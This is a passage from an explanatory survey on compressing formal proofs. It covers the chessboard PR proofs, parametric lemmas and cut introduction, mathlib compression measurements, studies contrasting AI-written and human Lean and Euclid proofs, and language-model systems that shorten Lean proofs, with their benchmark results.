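Once both patterns are excluded everywhere, few enough arrangements remain for an ordinary SAT solver to finish the proof. The PR proof has 7,598 clauses for a 20×20 board and 91,665 for a 50×50 board. Converting the larger proof to an older format without the PR rule increased it to 18.8 million clauses.

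The idea for the short proof came from Lingeling, but Lingeling's own proofs were far larger, and Heule and colleagues wrote a special tool to generate the clauses for the two patterns. Anyone can check the swaps with three dominoes. But the other half of each proof is still a solver's list of clauses, and unlike the colouring argument, the swaps don't explain why a covering is impossible.

Bryant and colleagues reintroduced the colouring argument in a form that a SAT proof can use. Each horizontal domino that crosses from one column to the next counts as +1 if its left half is on the colour of the missing corners, and as −1 otherwise. The total is the same at every boundary between columns, because each full column has equally many squares of both colours. But the missing corners require a total of −1 after the first column and +1 before the last. The proof records only the total's remainder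 after division by 3, which is enough to tell −1 from +1.

A solver can reuse any clause it has learned, but only for the same variables. Bryant and colleagues extended a standard proof format with lemmas that have parameters, like x in the lemma that P(x) implies P(x+2). One lemma can then establish that the total stays the same across a block of squares, and the proof can reuse it for other blocks. For a 1000×1000 board, this reduces the proof to less than a ninth of its size. For boards of about 380×380 or larger, the proof is smaller than the list of clauses that states the problem. But checking is still slow, and they could verify these proofs only for boards up to 420×420.

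The results for Mycielski graphs show how the saving grows when lemmas rest on other lemmas. These graphs are networks without triangles, and the graph Mₖ needs k colours if connected points must have different colours. The proof that k−1 colours are too few for Mₖ has k−1 cases, each relying on the corresponding claim about Mₖ₋₁. Without shared lemmas, every case needs its own copy of the proof for Mₖ₋₁.

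| Graph | Clauses added, with shared lemmas | Clauses added, without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| M₄ | 463 | 463 |
| M₅ | 2,680 | 3,761 |
| M₆ | 13,221 | 28,171 |
| M₇ | 59,190 | 211,033 |
| M₈ | 248,343 | 1,653,905 |

### Programs that invent lemmas

Bryant and colleagues designed their lemmas by hand. Provers such as Vampire generate lemmas in a sense, since they can reuse any clause they derive, but *Lemmas* (2023) notes that one may want more meaningful ones. Cut introduction is a method of searching for them by running cut elimination in reverse.

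The program starts with a cut-free proof and lists the values at which the proof uses each assumption. Suppose a proof of P(16) applies the rule at 0, 1, 2, …, 15. Each of these numbers is the sum of one from {0, 1, 2, 3} and one from {0, 4, 8, 12}. This suggests a lemma about any x, whose proof applies the rule at x, x+1, x+2 and x+3. The main proof can then use the lemma at 0, 4, 8 and 12, so four uses of the rule and four of the lemma replace sixteen uses of the rule.

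The program also has to work out what the lemma should state. *Introducing Quantified Cuts in Logic with Equality* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) starts with a clumsy version that is certain to work. This version joins everything the lemma's proof uses: P(x) implies P(x+1), P(x+1) implies P(x+2), and so on. The program then merges its parts, checking each time that the main proof still works. In this example it can simplify the lemma to "P(x) implies P(x+4)".

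A single lemma of this type can reduce the 1,024 uses for P(1024) to 64, with 32 in the lemma's proof and 32 in the main proof. Reducing them to 21 takes several lemmas that build on one another. The more general algorithm in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* can introduce such lemmas.

Hetzl and colleagues tried the single-lemma method on 2,849 Prover9 proofs that used at least one assumption at more than one value. It compressed 19 per cent of them. For another 49 per cent, it showed that no single lemma of this type would reduce the number of values the proof used. Many of those proofs were small and had little to compress. The method exceeded its one-minute time limit on most proofs that used more than about 50 values, so it did worst on long proofs, where compression would be most useful. The method counts only the values at which a proof uses its assumptions and lemmas,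 so the total number of steps can rise even as that count falls.

In 2010, Jiří Vyskočil, David Stanovský and Josef Urban presented a program that compresses proofs by inventing definitions. It looks for recurring expressions of the same shape and gives that shape a name. For example, x∗(y∗(z∗x)) has seven symbols, not counting parentheses. If expressions of this shape occur 50 times, with a single symbol for each of x, y and z, they take up 350 symbols. Abbreviating each as c(x, y, z) reduces this to 200, plus 12 for the definition. This shortens the formulas but leaves the number of inferences unchanged. The definitions in Boolos's inference do much more, because they make a new lemma possible.

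A lemma that barely shortens one proof can still greatly reduce the total length of thousands of proofs. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures* describes a program that merges the identical parts of up to 100,000 proofs into one graph. The program ranks the shared parts by how much they compress the collection, regardless of whether a mathematician would recognise the formulas they prove as ideas. Provers then receive, as extra axioms, the formulas that the top-ranked parts prove.

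### Is human mathematics the part that compresses?

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, propose that human mathematics is the tiny part of formal mathematics that nested definitions and lemmas compress strongly. Formal mathematics includes everything that follows from the axioms, and almost all of it is worthless. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a deliberately silly example of how worthless statements multiply. Joining every pair of ten propositions with "and" gives about 100 statements. Doing the same with the results gives about 10,000, and after five rounds there are about 10³².

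One way to model proofs is as strings of symbols, with definitions and lemmas as names for strings. The strings form a monoid, with joining as its operation. In a free abelian monoid, the order of the symbols doesn't matter. If there is only one symbol, the strings are whole numbers written as rows of strokes. With names for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, every number below a million takes at most 54 symbols, instead of up to 999,999 strokes.

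In a free monoid, such as the set of words made from the letters a and b, order matters. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such words with 1,000 letters. With 1,000 different symbols, including names for strings, there are only 1,000ˢ texts of s symbols, so most of these words still need about 100 symbols. Even the best choice of names therefore makes a typical word only about ten times shorter. Aksenov and colleagues prove more generally that if the number of names for strings of each length grows only polynomially with that length, the hardest words shrink by no more than a constant factor.

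They then examined about 464,000 definitions, theorems and other entries in mathlib, using a version from October 2025. For each entry they measured:

- its wrapped length, the number of tokens in its source text
- its unwrapped length, the number of basic symbols left after expanding every name completely
- its depth, the longest chain of entries it rests on

The median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth, and the deepest entries are about 300 levels down. One theorem in algebraic geometry has an unwrapped length of about 10¹⁰⁴. The median wrapped length hardly changes with depth, staying between roughly 50 and 120 tokens at most levels. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that mathlib behaves like the whole numbers with names for powers of ten, rather than like either of the two free-monoid models they analysed.

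A worthless library could show the same pattern of doubling. Starting from any true statement T₀, we can define T₁ as "T₀ and T₀", T₂ as "T₁ and T₁", and so on, and prove each from the one before. Every entry is short, but the unwrapped length doubles at each level, so strong compression isn't enough to make mathematics valuable. The mathlib data do support the weaker claim that human mathematics compresses well, but Aksenov and colleagues did not measure any other part of formal mathematics for comparison.

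Their case that the rest compresses badly is theoretical. They argue that a typical contradictory set of clauses has no short proof of the contradiction, and that radically compressing such proofs would contradict P ≠ NP. But P ≠ NP only rules out a fast method that works for every set of clauses, and short proofs might exist even if no program can find them quickly. Ruling out short proofs takes a further assumption, NP ≠ coNP. Compressibility also shouldn't be judged by one proof system, since the chessboard's resolution proofs are exponentially long but its PR proofs are short.

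The whole-number model doesn't fit mathlib perfectly either. In the model, each power of ten is defined as ten copies of the one before, so all the definitions are equally short, however far they expand. In mathlib, each extra token of wrapped length multiplies the typical unwrapped length by about 1.3. That would make sense if mathlib's entries were like ordinary numbers such as 7,204, but then wrapped length should also rise steadily with depth, and it barely does. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that mathlib contains a mixture of the two kinds, but say they can't yet identify which entries correspond to the powers of ten.

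The figure of 10¹⁰⁴ is a tree count for one way of building up the theorem, so the shortest proof without lemmas could be much smaller.

People's past choices about what to study could also have produced a library like mathlib. Barkeshli and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the compression paper, compare the development of mathematics to evolution, in which chance events matter as well as natural laws. Researchers could test the compression thesis further by taking the same measurements on formal proofs that people did not organise, such as the Lean code an AI model wrote for the Navier–Stokes result.

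## How do proofs written by AI differ from proofs written by people?

Three studies from October and November 2026 compared proofs written by AI with proofs written by people, two using Lean code and one using prose proofs of Euclid's theorems. In all three, AI systems tended to work out facts at the point where they needed them, while people more often proved something once and reused it. The apparent size of the difference depends heavily on which human proofs are used for comparison.

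### Intermediate claims that save nothing

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 projects chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. They contain about 36,000 theorems. He compared their proof terms, the complete proofs that Lean's kernel checks, with those in mathlib and in two research projects written by people, one on Carleson's theorem about Fourier series and the other on turning a sphere inside out.

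A Lean proof can establish an intermediate claim and then use it, like a lemma local to that proof. For example, to show that a ≤ c + 1 given a ≤ b and b ≤ c, we can first prove that a ≤ c, then note that anything at most c is also at most c + 1. The proof uses a ≤ c only once, so moving its argument to the place where it is needed makes the proof term slightly smaller.

By Aryal's count, naming a claim that the proof uses u times adds u + 1 steps, but the proof then gives the claim's argument once instead of u times. If the argument has 10 steps and the proof uses the claim three times, naming the claim adds 4 steps and saves 20.

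Among proofs of at least ten steps, intermediate claims make 40 per cent of OpenAI's larger, compared with 13 per cent of mathlib's. Nearly all the extra size comes from claims that a proof uses only once. These aren't necessarily bad for a reader, since they can mark stages in the argument. Mathlib's proofs also use about three quarters of their claims only once, but they contain far fewer claims.

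### Available and realised compression

A proof can also waste space by repeating an argument it could have stated once. To measure this, Aryal first expands every intermediate claim, as in cut elimination, which gives a proof of size S. A program then finds repeated pieces and names each one if doing so shortens the proof overall, which reduces the size to G. The available compression is log₂(S/G) bits, where one bit means halving the size of the expanded proof.

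The realised compression is log₂(S/A), where A is the size of the proof when it keeps only the author's own claims that save space. For example, if S is 800, G is 200 and A is 400, the available compression is 2 bits and the author has realised 1 of them, or 50 per cent. Claims that save no space don't lower this percentage, because A leaves them out.

| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
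|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| Proofs larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Available compression realised | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, for proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

The amounts behind these percentages are small. The available compression would shorten OpenAI's proofs by about 8 per cent on average (0.115 bits) and mathlib's by about 3 per cent (0.039 bits). Useful claims save slightly more per proof in OpenAI's proofs than in mathlib's, 0.035 bits against 0.029, but they account for a smaller share of the available compression because OpenAI's proofs contain about three times as much repetition to remove.

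Much of that repetition comes from automation. A tactic such as omega, which proves facts about whole-number arithmetic, writes a certificate into the proof term so that the kernel can check its answer. Certificates are very repetitive, and an author can't name the pieces inside them. OpenAI's proofs call such tactics 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for mathlib's. Mathlib's proofs are also repetitive where they use these tactics. For example, its proof that a certain eight-by-eight matrix has determinant 1 takes 561,653 steps when expanded, and naming the repeated pieces would reduce that to 21,052.

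Proofs without automation therefore give the fairer comparison, 55 per cent against 86. The two groups still overlap. If we picked one project at random from each, OpenAI's would realise the larger share about 36 per cent of the time.

Aryal's program recognises a repeated piece only if the copies are identical. A lemma such as "P(x) implies P(x+2) for every x" would replace pieces that contain different numbers, so the program can't detect that the lemma is missing. These measurements therefore don't show whether AI systems are better or worse than people at finding such lemmas.

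### First impressions that did not hold up

OpenAI's proofs are closer to those in human research projects than to mathlib's, both in length and in the share of hypotheses they leave unused. The median OpenAI project has 27 steps per theorem, compared with 29 in the research projects and 18.5 in mathlib. Most of the extra length over mathlib comes from automation. OpenAI's proofs leave 12 per cent of their hypotheses unused, compared with 14 per cent in the research projects and 8 per cent in mathlib.

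Other differences disappeared. The claims stated in OpenAI's proofs seemed to have slightly more potential to shorten them, but not in proofs that call no automation. Aryal also tested how much each project's separate lemmas shorten it. In his first 67 OpenAI projects, the lemmas seemed to achieve more compression than mathlib's, but with 94 projects the difference was no longer statistically significant.

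He also trained a simple language model on mathlib's source code and tested how well it predicted other code. It did much worse on OpenAI's code than on parts of mathlib left out of its training. However, the test mostly measured how closely an author followed mathlib's conventions. Three quarters of the gap came from the names of lemmas, hypotheses and definitions, and the human research code was nearly as hard to predict. The parts of the human projects intended for mathlib were as predictable as mathlib itself.

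Aryal compared the steps in OpenAI's proofs with those in mathlib. He reduced each step to its general form, such as "two equations give a third", and counted how often each form occurs. OpenAI's mix of steps differed from mathlib's 5.8 times as much as random samples of mathlib differ from the rest of the library, and still 3.4 to 3.9 times as much after he set aside the steps that tactics generate. The largest remaining difference was in chains of inequalities, which he acknowledges could be due to OpenAI's choice of topics. Subject matter may also partly explain the overall difference, since he did not compare projects within the same area of mathematics.

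### Whole libraries of AI-written Lean

In *Lean Census*, Justin Asher and Pietro Pellegrino compared the source code of four AI-written libraries with mathlib and two other human-written libraries. None of the seven is devoted to a single theorem.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate claims per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 |
| Median proof length, in tokens | 10–17 | 22–49 |
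| Private declarations | 1–4% | 14–37% |
| Instances | 5.4–10.7% | 0.8–3.2% |

The first row agrees with Aryal's finding that AI-written proofs state more intermediate claims. The second row must have a different explanation from the extra length he measured, because calling a tactic takes only a word or two of source code, however long its certificate is.

The last two rows concern reuse. Other files can't use a declaration (a theorem, definition or similar entry) that is marked private. An instance records that an object belongs to a general type, such as groups, so that Lean can apply theorems about all groups to it automatically. A library with few instances and many private declarations is harder to build on. In Atlas, an AI-written library from Meta, 61 per cent of the text belongs to declarations that the rest of the library uses exactly once, compared with 31 per cent in mathlib.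 Many of these declarations are lemmas used only to prove the next lemma in a chain.

The number of intermediate claims per theorem varies widely by subject, from 0.03 to 0.52 across Mathlib's own areas. Comparing two computer science libraries largely removes this effect. The human-written CSLib has 0.31 intermediate claims per theorem and the AI-written CSLib Frontier has 1.61, though the two libraries still differ in size and purpose.

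A proof's purpose matters a lot to how many intermediate claims it contains. Mathlib's community also keeps a collection of one-off proofs outside the main library, and these average 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, which is within the AI range. When people need to prove one result and don't expect anyone to build on it, they too leave facts inside the proof. But only 3.3 per cent of the declarations in this collection are private and 6.4 per cent are instances, similar to the other human-written libraries, so purpose doesn't explain why AI proofs differ on those two measures.

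### Proving Euclid again

Euclid's *Elements* allows AI and human proofs to be compared without differences in subject matter, because everyone can prove the same theorems from the same starting points. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three AI models prove all 465 propositions of the *Elements* in prose. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

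For each proposition, a separate copy of the model received the statement and a list of what it could cite: Euclid's definitions, postulates, "common notions" (general principles about equality and size) and earlier propositions. The model did not receive Euclid's proof, although the proof was almost certainly in its training data. The human proofs came from Thomas Heath's English translation.

Li and colleagues compared the sources that two proofs cite using the Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the two sets of citations, it is

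J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of items that both proofs cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If one proof cites four items, the other cites three, and two appear in both, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

The average was about 0.68 between two Opus runs and 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath. The higher figure comes from comparing a model with itself, so it mainly shows that Opus is consistent. One mathematician who proved the *Elements* three times might be just as consistent. Comparisons involving the other two models showed the same pattern. However, Li and colleagues had only one human version, so they couldn't measure how much two human authors would differ.

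The models also differed from Heath in the kinds of things they cited. About 40 per cent of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, against 13 per cent of Heath's. Part of this gap arises because the models had to list everything they used, while Heath's text often relies on a definition or postulate without citing it. An AI judge found that 68 per cent of Opus's proofs followed the same route as Heath's but with citations at a different level of detail. Another 5 per cent had identical citations, and 27 per cent took a different route.

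The tendency remains if we count only citations of earlier propositions, since the models cited propositions from further back in the *Elements* than Heath did. Even when Opus took a different route, nearly half of the items that only it cited were results that Heath's citations ultimately depend on.

For Proposition 18 of Book V, for example, the two proofs have no citations in common. The proposition states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Heath's proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction from three earlier propositions. The AI proof works from Euclid's definition of proportion. By that definition, a is to b as c is to d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is greater than, equal to or less than nd.

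A direct proof from this definition has to compare m(a + b) with nb, and m(c + d) with nd. If n is at most m, the first quantity is larger in both cases. If n is greater than m, we can subtract mb from both sides of the first comparison and md from both sides of the second. We then compare ma with (n − m)b, and mc with (n − m)d, and these comparisons agree because a is to b as c is to d. A modern reader may well find this easier than an argument by contradiction that depends on three other propositions.

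Li and colleagues suggest that building from foundations makes AI proofs wordier and harder to read. Their own figures offer little support for the link with length:

| Proofs by | Mean length in words | Citations to foundations | Proofs by a different route from Heath's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath | 314 | 13% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | 47.5% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | about 40% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | about 40% | 7% |

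GPT-6 Astra relied most on foundations and wrote the shortest AI proofs, while Fable 5.1 departed least from Heath's routes and wrote the longest. Li and colleagues inferred readability from how far back the citations reach and how they connect. They did not test whether readers understood the AI proofs less well.

### Possible explanations

*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) notes that developers often train models to write Lean proofs by rewarding them whenever Lean accepts the result. This reward does not penalize unnecessary claims, and they may help the model by dividing a hard goal into easier ones.

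*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) fits this explanation. Ilin and Nugent had Claude Code write a Lean proof of a graduate-level theorem in algebraic geometry, following a textbook proof. In several places it began proving that x = y, found it easier to show only that y = 0 if x = 0, and stopped there because the main theorem needed no more. One of them, an expert in Lean, reviewed the AI's 62 definitions and judged only one good. After two weeks of revisions, the AI had fixed the specific theorems that the review identified, but its definitions were no better. Asking for reusable work was therefore not enough to get it. Training could still explain this, but none of these studies compared models trained with different rewards.

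The wordiness of AI proofs depends partly on the prompt. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, had 13 models solve competition problems in prose, then asked another model to shorten each correct solution as much as possible without changing its argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. Instructions to be brief made the models more concise, but the stronger of two such prompts lowered their accuracy by a median of 10.9 percentage points, because the models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. The models' ranking by concision stayed mostly the same under these prompts, so wordiness also depends on the model.

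Prompts had much less effect on the choice of citations. When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer citing established propositions over foundations, its citations hardly changed. They tried this on only one model.

An AI system may also rebuild a result because it doesn't know that the library already has it. In Ilin and Nugent's project, one of the new definitions duplicated something in mathlib under a long and misleading name. Contributors to mathlib do this too. Caldwell describes a submission that reconstructed an existing result, and the accepted version replaced the reconstruction with a single line. However, the models proving Euclid had a list of everything they could cite. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a table with the statements of theorems from earlier books, 42 to 48 per cent of its citations still went to foundations. Aryal measured repetition within a single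 proof, which an author can notice without knowing the library.

The human proofs in these comparisons are also unusually polished. Reviewers send many mathlib submissions back for revision, and people have revised the library's older parts for years. *Lean Census* counts a library as human-written if people review every contribution, including those drafted with AI, so its results may reflect review as much as authorship.

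Aryal's human research projects give some idea of how much polish matters. In these projects, 26 per cent of proofs are larger with their claims than without, about halfway between the shares for mathlib and OpenAI, so polish and purpose could account for about half of that gap. But the projects' proofs that call no automation realise 82 per cent of the available compression, close to mathlib's 86 and far above OpenAI's 55. This is the best evidence that the difference isn't only due to editing, though it rests on just two human efforts.

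A better test would compare AI proofs with people's first drafts. Caldwell has collected 218 mathlib declarations as they were before and after review. Measuring both versions with Aryal's method would show how much of the gap comes from review.

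## How do language models shorten formal proofs?

Language models can also shorten the long proofs they write. A model reads a proof and writes another one for the same theorem, and Lean checks whether the new version is correct. Unlike a program that trims a proof, the model can bring in a method or lemma that the original never used. Many attempts fail, but they waste only computing time, because a program can discard them and keep the shortest version that Lean accepts.

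*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) presented GPT-f, a language model that wrote proofs for Metamath. GPT-f was built to find proofs, but 23 of its proofs were also shorter than the versions in the Metamath library, the first such result from a language model.

In 2024, Riyaz Ahuja and colleagues built ImProver to improve existing Lean proofs. They prompted GPT-4o rather than training a new model, and gave it relevant material retrieved from elsewhere and the proof state after each tactic, which lists what is known and what remains to be proved. ImProver could shorten proofs written by people, but this approach did little for the much longer proofs that AI systems were starting to produce.

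### Making proofs to practise on

In October 2025, Alex Gu and colleagues at Meta presented *ProofOptimizer*, which they describe as the first language model trained to simplify Lean proofs. Given a theorem s, the goal is a proof

p* = the x that minimises |x|, among all x that prove s,

where |x| is the number of Lean tokens in x.

Hardly any pairs of proofs before and after simplification existed, though these are the obvious training data for such a model, so Gu and colleagues had to produce their own long proofs. They took a large collection of mathematical problems and filtered out simple calculations. They then trained a model to turn a written solution into a proof sketch, a Lean proof that states a few main steps and leaves the details blank. For example, one sketch for a problem about summing the products of two sequences states a formula for each sequence and then one for the sum.

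Each blank became a separate theorem, which gave 518,000 theorems. Lean's automatic tactics immediately proved 41 per cent of them, so the developers discarded those as too easy. Goedel-Prover-V2, a language-model prover, tried the remaining 307,000 up to four times each and proved 145,000. Half of these proofs have more than 204 tokens, and the longest has 10,958.

### Two ways to train the model

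Gu and colleagues started from a small general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters and first taught it Lean. They then used expert iteration, in which a model learns from its own best attempts. Each round had three steps:

1. The model wrote four new versions of each proof.
2. Lean checked them, and a program kept the shortest correct version, or the old proof if no version was shorter.
3. The developers trained the model on pairs of old and new proofs, using only pairs in which the new proof had at most 0.8 times as many tokens as the old one.

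A cut from 100 tokens to 75 would pass this filter, but a cut to 90 would not. The filter steers the model toward substantial changes. Each round started from the proofs shortened in the previous round. If the 75-token proof later shrank to 55 tokens, the model could learn from both that cut and the full cut from 100 to 55.

The second method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The intended reward for replacing a proof x with a proof y is

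R(x, y) = (|x| − |y|) / |x|

if y is correct and no longer than x, and 0 otherwise. Cutting a proof from 100 tokens to 60 therefore earns 0.4. The paper prints the numerator as |y| − |x|, but that has the wrong sign, because it would give shorter proofs a negative reward. The model wrote eight versions of each proof, and training made a version more likely if its reward was above the average of the eight and less likely if it was below.

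The developers tested both methods on proofs that Goedel-Prover-V2 had written for two standard collections of problems. Of these proofs, 194 were for miniF2F, which consists mostly of school competition problems, and 75 were for PutnamBench, which comes from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. The table gives the average reduction in tokens when the model has one attempt at each proof and when it keeps the best of 32.

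| Model | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not trained for this task | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| Small model before this training | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| After three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| After two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
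| After two rounds, then reinforcement learning on the test proofs themselves | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

Reinforcement learning gave much better results on a single attempt but made the attempts more alike. Making 31 more attempts to shorten a PutnamBench proof added only 6 percentage points after reinforcement learning, compared with 18 after expert iteration. Variety helps a search that tries many versions and keeps the best one, so expert iteration did better with 32 attempts. Adding proof states to Gemini's prompt, much as ImProver did with GPT-4o, improved Gemini's results by at most about two points.

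### Shortening in rounds

For their best results, Gu and colleagues first used Lean's linter, a program that flags questionable code, to find and delete tactics that left the proof state unchanged. This shortened the proofs by 7 to 9 per cent on average.

The model trained by expert iteration then shortened each proof over eight rounds. In each of the first six, it wrote 64 versions of the proof, and the shortest correct one became the starting point for the next round. The developers raised the number of versions to 1,024 for the last two rounds. The average proof length fell from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench.

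These are reductions of 78 and 45 per cent, but the paper's headline figures are 87.9 and 57.2 per cent. The lower figures compare average proof lengths before and after shortening, while the headline figures average the percentage reductions of individual proofs. Suppose one proof shrinks from 100 tokens to 10 and another from 1,000 to 500. The individual reductions are 90 and 50 per cent, which average 70, but the average length falls from 550 tokens to 255, a reduction of only 54 per cent, because the long proof contains most of the tokens. Since the model shortened long proofs by a smaller percentage than short ones, the headline figures overstate how well it did on the long proofs, which most need shortening.

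The developers also tried to repair failed attempts by sending each one, with Lean's error messages, to Goedel-Prover-V2. On miniF2F it repaired 2,840 of 4,564 failures, but most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals. Even after the linter had trimmed them, only 137 were shorter than the best version the model had already found. In one case, the model had replaced a 126-token proof with a few lines that didn't quite work, and the repair put back so many of the original steps that the result had 93 tokens. Letting the small model make another 64 attempts gave slightly better results than repair and took less computing time.

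A harder test used Lean proofs that the language-model prover Seed-Prover wrote for four problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proof of Problem 1 is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the corresponding prose proof.

| Problem | Original tokens | Tokens after shortening | Reduction | Checking speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% | 1.02 times as fast |
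| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% | 1.02 times as fast |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% | 1.25 times as fast |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% | 1.81 times as fast |

This took about 3,000 GPU-hours per problem, or four months on a single chip. The proofs were too long for the model to handle whole, so it shortened the proof of each lemma separately. The proof of Problem 4, for instance, consists of 88 theorems and lemmas. Their statements stayed the same, so the model could not merge two lemmas, drop one or replace the overall plan, and a reader would still face all 88 in the same arrangement.

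### Shorter proofs that take longer to check

Shortening usually made proofs faster to check. Of the 194 miniF2F proofs, 114 became more than 10 per cent faster and 56 more than 50 per cent faster. But some became much slower, usually because the model had replaced an efficient argument with brute force. For example, a proof that a statement holds for every whole number in a range can give a general reason or call a tactic that splits the problem into one case per number. Calling the tactic takes only a few tokens, no matter how many cases Lean then has to check.

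Gu and colleagues therefore repeated the search, minimising heartbeats instead of tokens. Heartbeats are Lean's count of the work it does to process a proof. This time no miniF2F proof became noticeably slower, 138 became more than 10 per cent faster and 81 more than 50 per cent faster. The proofs were slightly longer than those from the first search but still far shorter than the originals.

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, found the same conflict between proof length and checking time with a newer system. When it minimised length on miniF2F, the average proof took twice as long to check, even though the total checking time fell. The two measures differ, again, because the average gives each proof's percentage change equal weight. A proof that goes from half a second to five seconds counts as 900 per cent slower, which can outweigh many large savings on slow proofs. When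 the system favoured changes known to reduce checking time, the average proof became 30 per cent faster to check.

### Untrained models catch up

Lean Refactor uses existing models without retraining them. Lu and colleagues compared more than 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs and had a language model extract 9,237 strategies from them. Each strategy includes an example and a description of when and how to apply it. Given a proof, the system looks up strategies that seem to fit parts of that proof. A model then plans a series of changes, makes them one at a time and uses Lean's error messages to correct mistakes.

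Lu and colleagues ran the system on the proofs Gu and colleagues had used, with Gemini 3 Flash as the model. They also tested versions with parts removed.

| System | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| *ProofOptimizer* | 87.9% | 57.2% |
| Lean Refactor | 88.4% | 70.4% |
| Lean Refactor with strategies chosen at random | 83.7% | 59.4% |
| Lean Refactor without strategies | 83.4% | 62.0% |
| Lean Refactor without strategies or planning | 79.4% | 37.0% |

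Planning made the largest difference on PutnamBench, where the proofs are longer. Without a plan, the model tended to get stuck correcting its own errors. The comparison between the two systems is less clear because they differ in both the model and the number of attempts. Gemini 3 Flash is far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter model, but Lean Refactor called it only 30 times per proof, while the smaller model had made more than 2,400 attempts. The results show that a good model without training for this task can match or beat a small model trained for it, but they don't show which method is better when both use the same model.

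*ImProver 2* shows more directly what training adds. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human-written research code, rewarding fewer tactics instead of fewer tokens. Before training, the model removed an average of 0.12 tactics per theorem. Giving it proof states, relevant lemmas and a prose summary of the proof raised this to 0.24, and training raised it to 0.33. GPT-5, set to reason at length, did better than the trained model without any training for the task, removing 0.66 tactics per theorem on its own and 0.88 with the additional information.

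A simple program can also match a language model on some proofs. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a program that tries a fixed list of 15 automatic tactics wherever a step in a proof completes a goal. It also deletes unused facts and merges repeated ones. One edit can make another possible, so Bourigault ran the program on its own output until nothing changed. On 99 miniF2F proofs, this removed 29.8 per cent of the tokens, more than any combination Bourigault tried of the program and a 7-billion-parameter language model. On 19 PutnamBench proofs, the program removed 16.1 per cent, and alternating it with a trained model raised this to 20.3 per cent.

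These reductions are much smaller than those of the other systems, but the study used different proofs, averaged its results differently and gave the language models far fewer attempts. Comparisons within the study are therefore more informative. A model that made local edits did about as well with four examples in its prompt as after training. Training helped a model that rewrote whole proofs, raising its reduction on PutnamBench from 2.8 to 5.5 per cent.

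Bourigault also found that a model can appear to have learned mathematics when it has only learned a pattern in the search data. In one case, the search that produced each list of candidate tactics stopped at its first success, so the tactic that worked was always the last one tried. A model picked the right tactic every time, but so did a rule that always chose the last one. When Bourigault recorded the results of all 15 tactics, which removed this shortcut, the trained model picked the best one 70 per cent of the time.

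How much a proof shrinks depends at least as much on who wrote it as on the system shortening it. One pass of Bourigault's program removed 19.7 per cent of the tokens from AI-written miniF2F proofs but only 0.27 per cent from a sample of mathlib. *ImProver 2* removed an average of 1.28 tactics per theorem from a physics library and 0.016 from mathlib. Lean Refactor cut proofs from four human-written research projects by 20 to 34 per cent. Mathlib's reviewers have evidently already removed most of what these systems would cut.

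### The Lean Refactor Arena

The most recent results come from the Lean Refactor Arena, a competition in November 2026. Entrants received working proofs of 60 theorems, ten from PutnamBench and fifty from five Lean libraries, and had to improve the proofs without changing the theorems. Each proof's score is the average of three percentages: the reduction in tokens, the reduction in heartbeats and the share of specified Lean versions in which the proof works. The score includes the third because Lean updates often break existing proofs. An unchanged proof scores 33.3, since it saves nothing but works in every version.

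*Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the winner among entries that used freely available models. The team took a Qwen model without further training and gave it tools to search Lean's libraries, inspect proof states, identify slow tactics and test new versions. The model had almost eight hours per proof. The entry scored 82.2, which means that tokens and heartbeats fell by an average of 73 per cent. For a final clean-up, a program with no language model tried 16 kinds of mechanical change, which contributed only 0.1 points.

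Entries that used commercial models did better. The best scored 92.6, which requires an average reduction of at least 88 per cent in tokens and heartbeats. *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (Cheng, 2026) describes the eighth-place entry, which scored 86.3. The entry cut tokens by 77 per cent and heartbeats by 82 per cent, and spent less than $3 per proof on model fees. Over nine tenths of the improvement came in its first stage, which accounted for about 40 per cent of those fees.

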